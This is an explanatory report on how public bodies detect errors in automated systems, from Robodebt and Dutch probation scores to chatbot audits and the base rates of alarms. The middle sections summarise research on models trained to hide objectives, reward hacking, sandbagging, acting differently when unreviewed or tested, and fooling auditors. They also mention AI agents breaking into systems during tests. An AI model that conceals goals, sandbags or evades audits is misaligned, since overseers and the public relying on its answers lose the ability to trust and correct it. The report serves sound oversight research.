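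In 2020, the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to a summary of the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. In a legal sense, the error rate on review was therefore 100%. Some of the people affected may have under-reported their pay, but averaging couldn't lawfully prove it. The inquiry also found that averaging often gave inaccurate results.

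Government lawyers saw the problem first, advising the Department of Social Services in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal difficulty. Complaints then became public, and by the end of 2016 the press was questioning the accuracy and legality of the debts.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission later found that a senior official didn't tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice at a meeting in January 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then found, on the balance of probabilities, that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but judged that there was too little admissible evidence for a prosecution.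 An inspector who relies on a department's account of its own legal advice can end up giving official approval to an unlawful system.

Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, correctly ruled in 2017 that the debts were unenforceable. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department did not appeal against his decisions or similar ones, and did not change its practice. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. By not appealing, the department could lose repeatedly without most other claimants finding out.

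The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch hadn't read the decision. Under questioning, she said that 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is a fair point, but a branch of that size could record the reason for each defeat in a word or two. A monthly count of those reasons might have shown that the department kept losing cases over averaging.

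The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman's report and continued until late 2019. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and in November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The announcement came more than four years after the launch, nearly three years after the public criticism and about five years after the first legal advice.

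### What inspectors find

Inspectors can test a system without waiting for a complaint, as the US Treasury's tax inspectors did when they checked a chatbot's answers. They can also examine how a public body would learn about errors. In 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found a serious gap in how the VA would do so.

The VA gives its medical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they can use with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising information. The department had no feedback loop for errors in clinical use of the tools and no way to detect patterns in them.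 It required testing, monitoring and extra human oversight for another tool that drafts notes from recorded visits, but not for the chat tools, which VA leaders compared to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than finding existing pages.

The inspectors also searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, and found no mention of AI. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. This is very weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the form had no category for AI and patients' records didn't show which notes a chat tool had drafted. If a drafted note left out an allergy and the patient had a reaction, a safety manager might simply record a medication error. The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the hallucination rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were serious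 enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Those notes came from a different setting, so the rate may not apply to the VA, but errors of this kind are clearly possible.

The VA Office of Inspector General first raised concerns in January, in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the full report in June, the department had given its patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and added safety information to the support materials for new tools. It agreed to consider extending the stricter safeguards to chat tools and to bring AI into its existing safety monitoring. It accepted only "in principle" a recommendation to define which clinical uses are permitted. It also planned to add an AI category to the error-reporting system. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027.

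The Netherlands Court of Audit, which scrutinises central government, has examined a wider range of systems. It developed basic requirements for algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), then applied them in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose nine algorithms that were in use, favouring those with a large effect on the public or a high risk of misuse, and included both simple and complex ones.

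The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. Those three matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, checked benefit payments and decided whether people were medically fit to drive. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so somebody could have altered either without authority. The office responsible for identity data couldn't verify for itself that a bought-in algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The police didn't check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The auditors called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

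These are mostly failures of control, and they don't show how many decisions were wrong. Often the operators don't know either. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had abandoned. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations couldn't say whether they were performing as expected. The auditors also warned that organisations assess the risks of their own systems and have an incentive to rate them as low-risk, because low-risk systems have to meet fewer requirements.

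The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a similar framework in 2021. Under its monitoring section, an agency should plan regular checks, decide in advance how much drift is acceptable, and record the results and any corrections. The agency should also regularly reassess whether the system is still useful and under what conditions it could extend the system to new tasks. An inspector can use this as a checklist, although each agency sets its own limits for drift.

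Inspections can also uncover errors that nobody has reason to complain about. Dutch probation officers use a formula called OXREC to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime, and they use the estimate in their advice to the courts. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) found three faults in the software, which had given incorrect predictions since it was introduced in 2018. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the software had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people, mishandled drug use and ignored serious psychological problems.

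The inspectors simulated the software working as its designers had intended and estimated that about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one. An offender whose risk is scored too low is unlikely to appeal, and a future victim never sees the score. The formula was public, and a law professor had criticised it in 2020 for possible ethnic profiling, but reading a published formula can't reveal that the software applies it wrongly. The inspectorate didn't study how far the scores had influenced advice or sentences. DutchNews.nl reports that the probation service used the algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year and has now stopped.

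### People who never complain

The weakness of relying on complaints is that many people with good reason to complain never do. They may not know that a machine was involved. In the Netherlands, only 5% of the systems in the 2024 survey appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. People may also fail to recognise a wrong answer. If the chatbot tells the carer that she would lose her grant at £190 a week, she may turn down the job and never learn that she could have taken it. With no decision to appeal against and no known reason to complain, she would be missing from the operator's count of complaints. Others see the mistake but give up because they are ill, short of time or afraid of the agency that pays them.

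Clear notice would help with some of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people on their websites when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language and provide a clear way to seek a review. It also recommended making the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The student in the Robodebt example would have nothing to check if her letter read only "our computer has found an overpayment", but she could see at once what had gone wrong if it read "we divided your annual pay by 26".

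Reporting a mistake should also take as little effort as possible. An operator could put a link under each chatbot answer that sends the user's comment with the answer's reference number. If the operator also records the sources of every answer, one complaint could lead to corrections for people who never realised they had been misled. Counter and telephone staff often hear about the same problem from several people, and the Royal Commission wanted them to have better ways of reporting it to managers.

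None of this helps a person who believes a false answer, so an operator still has to check samples of answers against the rules. The operator also has to check samples for errors in people's favour, such as the low OXREC scores.

Inspections tend to come late. The Dutch inspectorate examined OXREC seven years after its introduction, and Michigan finished its review two years after the automatic decisions had stopped. Small, regular reviews could be much faster. In the autumn of 2013, a reviewer could have checked ten of Michigan's computer-only findings, picked at random, in perhaps a few days. If 85% of all such findings were wrong, the reviewer would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least five mistakes.

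Publishing reversal rates would let outsiders notice a problem even if the agency ignored it. But the rate depends on how many people appeal, so the agency should publish the number of decisions, appeals and reversals for each type of decision, along with the results of a random review of unchallenged cases. It should also count the cases it concedes before a hearing. Otherwise it could settle with everyone who had a strong case, fight only the weak cases and report a low reversal rate while a faulty rule stayed in use.

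## Whether seeing the answers is enough

Most people see only a system's output, so their complaints start there. The output is often enough to reveal a problem. If the carers' chatbot gives everyone a limit of £180, a person can find the error by asking one question and checking the answer against the regulations. Deliberately hidden distortions are much harder to find. A chatbot that omits carers' right to work only when a question contains the words "on my own" will pass almost any test, and researchers disagree about how well a checker with black-box access can detect such behaviour.

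### The case for more access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can prove that a fault exists by finding a question that brings it out, but failing to find such a question proves very little, because a finite number of questions can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

Their example of what white-box access could add is a check for sycophancy, specifically whether a model changes its answers to please conservatives or liberals. An outside tester can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. A checker with white-box access could also try to tell from the model's activations which side the user is on. If that proved impossible, it would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. The idea is less useful for carers. Living alone affects entitlement to many benefits,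 so a good chatbot has to take account of it, and finding it in the activations wouldn't show that the chatbot misuses it.

For a government chatbot, documents may help more than weights, because an auditor can read the system prompt. Casper and colleagues add that code and the developer's own test results help auditors decide where to look.

### The case for testing from outside

Anyone who has the app can test it without permission. Reporters put questions to America.gov within hours of its launch, and the White House had no chance to choose the reporters or agree on the questions.

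Outside testers also examine what the public receives. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it works on any kind of model and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. For a chatbot, those results include the effects of its pages and filters, which a scan of the weights would miss.

Rivals can also repeat the test. An opposition party that distrusts a newspaper's report about the chatbot can type in the same questions, but very few people could check a claim about the chatbot's activations.

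Scoring systems lack most of these advantages. Outsiders cannot submit invented benefit claims and see the resulting fraud scores, so even black-box access requires the agency's consent or a legal power.

### What a finite set of questions leaves open

A hypothetical chatbot accepts only ten questions, one for each weekly wage from £150 to £240 in steps of £10, and replies "keep" or "lose". An auditor asks six of the questions and gets six correct answers. Each of the other four questions has two possible answers, so 2⁴, or 16, different chatbots would have passed this test. One of the 16 is right about every wage and another is wrong about all four untested wages, so the chatbot's true accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

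*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) calls the systems that fit the answers so far "plausible" models. It measures the remaining doubt by how widely these models differ on the quantity the auditor wants to estimate. Here, that spread is 40 percentage points.

An auditor who knows something about how the system works can test it with far fewer questions. If the auditor reads the toy chatbot's code and learns that it compares each wage with a single limit, two questions are enough, because "keep" at £200 and "lose" at £210 settle all ten answers. A language model doesn't have to follow such a simple rule, and may answer correctly about a wage of £190 but wrongly when somebody adds "on my own" to the question.

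Real chatbots also accept far more than ten questions. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token texts than particles in the known universe. The theory of plausible models also assumes that a system gives the same answer when the auditor repeats a question, but a chatbot may not.

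### Experiments with planted behaviour

The theory shows that a hidden fault can survive testing but not how often it will. To find out, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people or software to look for it.

In a 2025 experiment led by Anthropic researchers, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model pursued high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four attempts on one model are too few to compare levels of access. The experiment also didn't include harmless models designed to attract false accusations, a gap later researchers tried to fill.

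Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using an AI investigator instead of people. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, itself a language model, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about what was hidden. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator always had ordinary chat, and in most conditions it had one extra tool:

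| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's activations | 22.3% |
| A helper that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gives the model varied fragments of text to complete | 58.0% |

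The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models, but the best black-box tools did better even on those models. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points above ordinary chat.

The investigator had more control than a member of the public has, so this favours outside testing less than it seems to. The three helpers require dictating the start of a reply or changing the format of the conversation, which a government website won't normally allow. Even in ordinary chat, the investigator could write the system prompt. A journalist with only the app would probably do worse than 35.5%.

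One planted behaviour resembles the carers' problem because it depends on who is asking. The model praised the work of anyone who claimed to be an Anthropic researcher and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the helper got the model to write the user's messages, the imaginary users often claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar test of the carers' model might produce imaginary users who live alone.

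Every model in this comparison concealed something, so the results don't include a false alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did test for false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests ("sandbagging"), and another team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

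Training on one correct example of a task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of training than earlier work. The researchers reasoned that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to display it openly. They made five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review its replies. Using ten prompting methods, each tried 100 times on every model, they couldn't distinguish the misbehaving models from the sound ones. They then trained each pair on 450 blatant examples of the misbehaviour, updating only 5% of the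 weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden tendency picked up the behaviour faster.

The auditor needs to guess the behaviour but not the trigger. Somebody who suspected that the carers' model was hiding the right to work could train it on answers that hide that right, without thinking of the trigger "on my own". The method also worked on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, which was already known to sometimes claim it had run code when it hadn't. For that behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all, but it produced none of the effect for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have.

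Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could offer such tests through the interfaces that already let customers train their models, so auditors wouldn't need the weights. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also needs a baseline, either a similar model believed to be sound or behaviours nobody suspects.

Che and colleagues found a similar advantage in a different task. They tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge from 65 versions of a model trained to suppress it. On 64, further training recovered at least as much as the best of five methods that relied only on questions. It did at least as well on 60 against a private question-based method from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Further training can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unusually clever question might reveal. But suppressed knowledge is different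 from a planted falsehood, so these figures don't measure how often training would expose a false earnings limit.

Together, the experiments provide little evidence that reading a model's activations works better than asking it good questions. Being able to train a copy of the model seems more valuable, at least when the fault is in its weights.

### Tests that the operator can recognise

An operator that recognises an audit may give the auditor better answers than it gives the public. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explains that manipulation is easier for an operator that sees all the audit questions before answering any.

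*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor whose only access to a system is through a channel that the operator provides for audits. If the operator knows the questions and what the auditor is measuring, it can return answers that meet the standard, and asking more questions won't expose it. The auditor needs something from outside the channel to compare the answers with.

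For a chatbot, the public app provides that comparison. A tester can use it at varied times to ask questions chosen at random from the kinds people really ask. As long as the operator can't recognise the tests, it can't give testers better answers than it gives the public.

Random questions also let the tester draw conclusions about questions that weren't asked. If 500 random answers are all correct, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of answers to questions of that kind are wrong (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). Even so, a random sample can miss a distortion that depends on a rare phrase.

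Fraud scores require a different approach, because the auditor has to use the agency's channel and often has no right answer for each claim. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes hidden check questions, whose answers the auditor has obtained independently. For example, the auditor could hide some real claims among the test cases after learning their scores from the claimants' own letters. If the agency alters m of n answers without knowing which cases are checks, the chance of catching it is:

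1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

Here k is the number of checks and q is the chance that each one works as intended. Suppose the agency alters 25 of 500 scores and the auditor has included 40 reliable checks, so q is 1. The chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If only 80% of the checks work, the chance falls to about 80%. These calculations assume the agency changes scores without regard to which claims are checks, so the checks must look like all the other claims.

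### When the operator is the suspect

If officials may have distorted a chatbot themselves, they shouldn't choose the auditor, the questions or the staff the auditor interviews. A legislature, a court or an independent audit office could appoint the auditor instead. The auditor would also need a legal right to see the prompt, logs and change records, and to publish any refusal. Existing public auditors in Britain, Canada or America could do some of this work, but they would need technical staff or outside help.

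Casper and colleagues draw on financial auditing for rules about auditor independence. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts auditors' conflicts of interest, and a regulator enforces common standards. Casper and colleagues warn that without legal requirements, AI developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors can see.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing access than it may appear, because auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also describe remote access that lets auditors run almost any analysis on a model without copying its weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version, then send them to the company to run on the real model.

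On-site auditors still need to test from outside. An official could give them a harmless prompt while the service runs another, much as Australia's Ombudsman received an incomplete account of the legal advice on Robodebt. Attestation could help show that the service is running the prompt they were given. A simpler precaution is asking the public app questions from an ordinary phone and checking whether the answers are consistent with the files.

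### The promises of September 2026

AI companies have recently offered outsiders much more access, for reasons that have little to do with government chatbots. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to use "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

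CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of a trial OpenAI had already held that summer with two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

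Anthropic has since gone considerably further, giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can disclose the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's permission to publish.

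Anthropic's choice of evaluators has also raised questions about independence. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not, for example, own shares in the company or receive funding from it. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that was already its business partner and that it planned to pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. If the funding rule applies to every tier, the planned payments would disqualify Accenture.

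On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them "some of the same internal resources" as its own researchers, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo has six people and four months for the work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The post welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

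Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism more sharply, objecting that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and must approve what Transluce sees. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support its objections. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. So Anthropic has largely kept its promise, at least with METR, but OpenAI has only partly kept its own.

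Access is also less useful without enough time and staff. Mother Jones describes an earlier investigation at OpenAI in which three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The evaluators are studying the companies' models and safety practices, and the White House pledge, as NPR describes it, also covers the companies. Google and Elon Musk's AI company, which supply the models behind America.gov, both signed the pledge. None of this amounts to an audit of a government chatbot. An evaluator inside Google might confirm that Gemini was sound without seeing the instructions a government customer had added.

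### Using models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes an approach that would avoid much of this dispute. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that trying to explain an opaque model after the fact perpetuates bad practice, and that organisations should use models that people can understand from the start for high-stakes decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. This rule would rarely allow black boxes for such decisions.

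The proposal suits fraud scores well. Suppose a system gives a claim 30 points for a late payslip, 20 for a recent change of address and 50 for a job the claimant didn't declare. An investigator looks at any claim with 60 points or more. A carer with a late payslip and a new address can work out that she scored 50. There are only eight possible combinations, so an inspector can check them all, which removes the problem of unasked questions.

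An interpretable rule can still be wrong, as Robodebt's division by 26 was, or the software can apply it incorrectly, as happened with the Dutch probation scores.

The proposal is much harder to extend to systems that answer in free text. Nobody can write out a language model's behaviour as a short table of points, and there is no obvious interpretable substitute that could discuss any subject a citizen might raise. Rudin's rule also covers only decisions, and a chatbot's answers usually aren't decisions.

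A public body could still avoid using the language model for the most important step. The model would extract the facts from the carer's question (carers' grant, £190 a week), a published rule would compare her pay with the limit, and the chatbot would display wording that an official had approved. The model might still mistake "care grant" for help with nursery fees, but the chatbot could show the carer the facts it had used and ask her to confirm them. This would work for limits, dates and amounts, but would be much less useful for an open question such as "What help can I get?" A system that only offers fixed answers may also leave many people without an answer, as the American tax authority's chatbot did.

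### A trial that could settle it

A blinded trial is needed to test the argument about access. Organisers would make many private copies of a realistic government chatbot and plant a known distortion in half of them. Some distortions would affect every carer, while others would appear only in response to a rare phrase. The organisers would plant them in different parts of the system, including the weights, the prompt, the filters and the stored pages. The other half of the copies would give sound answers but have harmless peculiarities, such as an odd writing style, to test for false alarms.

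Separate teams would then investigate the copies for the same amount of time but with different access. One group would have only the app, and another would have direct control of the model's input. A third group would also get the prompt, documents and logs, and a fourth would get the weights as well, with permission to train the model. The scoring could follow the strict rules of Taylor and colleagues' game. To win, their auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, be no more than 50% suspicious of any sound model, and give evidence that a referee could follow.

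Such a trial would have to be large. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models and one team of auditors were too few to estimate detection rates. Suppose investigators find 35.5% of distortions with one level of access and 58% with another, the figures for ordinary chat and the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the organisers would need about 73 distorted copies at each level. If they added as many sound copies and allowed 32 hours per copy, as in the first phase of the sandbagging game, each level would take one person about three years. AI investigators could do much of this work more cheaply, and human teams could repeat a sample of it.

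The organisers should report the results separately for each kind of distortion, because an average could hide the one that matters most here. If teams with only the app found the rare phrases nearly as often as everyone else, a public body could allow automated outside testing and spend less on inspections. If they found almost none, passing an outside test would be no evidence that a system was free of such distortions, and the case for giving independent auditors a legal right to look inside the system would be much stronger.

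## Whether a public body can act on the alarms

A detector can only raise an alarm, and someone then has to read the answer, decide whether it is wrong and fix the cause. People who favour automatic monitoring expect more alarms to lead to more corrections, while sceptics expect more alarms than staff can review. Which of these happens depends largely on how rare the distortions are.

### Why most alarms are false

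Suppose a national chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and 50 of them are distorted. (The numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) A detector catches 90% of the distorted answers and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It raises 45 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 4%.

The general formula is:

precision = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

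Here b is the share of answers that are distorted (0.0005), d is the share of distorted answers that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate. Because b is so small, lowering f can improve precision far more than raising d. A perfect catch rate would raise precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 31%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. If the software catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson assumed these rates. He believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore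 alarms that were mostly false, even if there were few enough to investigate. He added that security people have long known that ordinary alarm systems are easiest to get past during the day, when false alarms have made the staff lax.

### Adding a second check

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it catches 80% of distorted answers and flags 5% of sound ones. The operator can act only when both detectors flag an answer, or whenever either does:

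| Set-up | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 87 hours |
| First detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate | 45 | 100 | 31% | 12 hours |
| Both detectors must flag the answer | 36 | 50 | 42% | 7 hours |
| Either detector may flag it | 49 | 5,950 | 0.8% | 500 hours |

Reviewing only the alarms that both detectors raise misses nine of the distortions that the first detector caught, but cuts review time by more than 90%. These figures assume that the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. If odd wording causes false alarms in both, so that the second repeats half of the first one's, precision is only about 7%.

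In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, so the others caught 22 errors that the best one missed. However, the combined total includes errors that only one system caught, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that check AI-written clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, failed to make the models reliable enough to use on individual notes. If the carers' chatbot leaves out that carers may work, a second AI checking the answer may well miss the omission.

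### How a stricter detector can correct more errors

Suppose the national chatbot has three reviewers, who can each check 72 alarms a day. Together they can check 216 of the first detector's 1,045 daily alarms. If they check alarms in random order, they see about nine of the 45 real distortions, and the backlog grows by more than 800 alarms a day.

The operator now makes the detector stricter. Its false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but it catches only 60% of distortions, since a stricter setting usually misses more. It raises 30 real alarms and 100 false ones, and the reviewers can check them all that day. They see 30 distortions instead of nine, although the detector catches fewer than before.

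Grouping the alarms by source page helps even more. Suppose 40 people a day ask about the carers' earnings limit and an outdated page makes all 40 answers wrong. The first detector flags about 36 of them. On an accurate page with the same traffic, it would flag 0.4 answers a day on average (40 × 0.01), and five or more on only about one day in 20,000. A reviewer would notice the carers' page immediately, and correcting it would deal with all 36 alarms. False alarms can cluster too, for example on a page with unusual wording, but a reviewer can dismiss the cluster after reading a few answers.

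By waiting briefly, an operator can see whether a cluster of alarms is forming. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to an alarm, because acting on every one is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. An operator could wait an hour before acting on a single alarm about opening times, but shouldn't wait that long if the alarm concerns an evacuation notice.

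The sceptics' argument gets stronger if AI also increases the amount of work that needs checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a preprint, describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

The case for automatic flags is strongest where errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. The papers averaged at least four mistakes each. The checker caught only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted.

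Benefit payments may also have enough errors for flags to work well. From October 2027, American states will have to pay part of the cost of food benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the money they issue. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways for experienced staff to check cases before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranked cases by risk. In the second, a language model flagged specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that didn't match the recorded wages. The third combined the two.

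Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, the risk model alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. AI flags did worse partly because Chohlas-Wood assumed that the flags couldn't reveal a job the applicant had never mentioned. Where both the risk model and the combined method succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much staff time.

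These results come from a simulation that assumes 80% of flags point to real errors. Chohlas-Wood varied many other assumptions, such as review times and the share of errors that the AI flags, but kept this one fixed. If each flag takes five minutes to review, staff would spend about six minutes per real error. If only 4% of flags were correct, as with the chatbot's first detector, they would spend about two hours. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that whether AI can find these errors reliably is still an open question.

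### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each answer a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. It makes sense to review an answer if the harm that the review is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × r × H > c

Here p is the probability that the answer is distorted, r is the chance that the reviewer notices and corrects the distortion, H is the harm the distortion would otherwise do, and c is the cost of the review. The operator can estimate p from its own records, as the share of past alarms with similar scores that were real.

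Suppose a review costs £3 in staff time and reviewers correct half the distortions they see. A wrong opening time wastes a journey worth £20, so a review is worthwhile only if p, the probability that a flagged answer is distorted, is above 30% (3 ÷ (0.5 × 20)). For the first detector's alarms, p is 4%, so they aren't worth reviewing. A wrong earnings limit might cost a carer £2,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.3% and makes an alarm with the same 4% probability well worth reviewing.

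A wrong emergency notice might tell residents that a flooded road is safe. If the expected harm is £100,000, the threshold for checking it is 0.006%. About 0.05% of all the system's outputs are distorted, so if notices are no more reliable than the rest, somebody should check every notice before it goes out, whether or not it triggers an alarm. Delay can be deadly, so an official should be on duty to check notices immediately. The software should require much stronger evidence to block a notice than to request a review, because blocking a genuine flood warning could be worse than sending a slightly inaccurate one.

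With only three reviewers, many alarms above these thresholds may go unread. The operator can rank them by p × H. A 4% alarm about the earnings limit scores £80, while a 60% alarm about opening times scores £12, so the reviewers should check the carer's answer first. If they run out of time while alarms scoring £80 are still waiting, each £3 review they couldn't do would have prevented £40 of harm on average, which is a good argument for hiring another reviewer.

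When a chatbot replies instantly, reviewing an alarm helps the person who asked the question only if the software held back the answer or the operator can contact her. Otherwise, the review helps only people who ask later.

### What reviewers catch

The assumption that reviewers correct half the distortions they see may be too optimistic. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care doctors. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the doctors submitted 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

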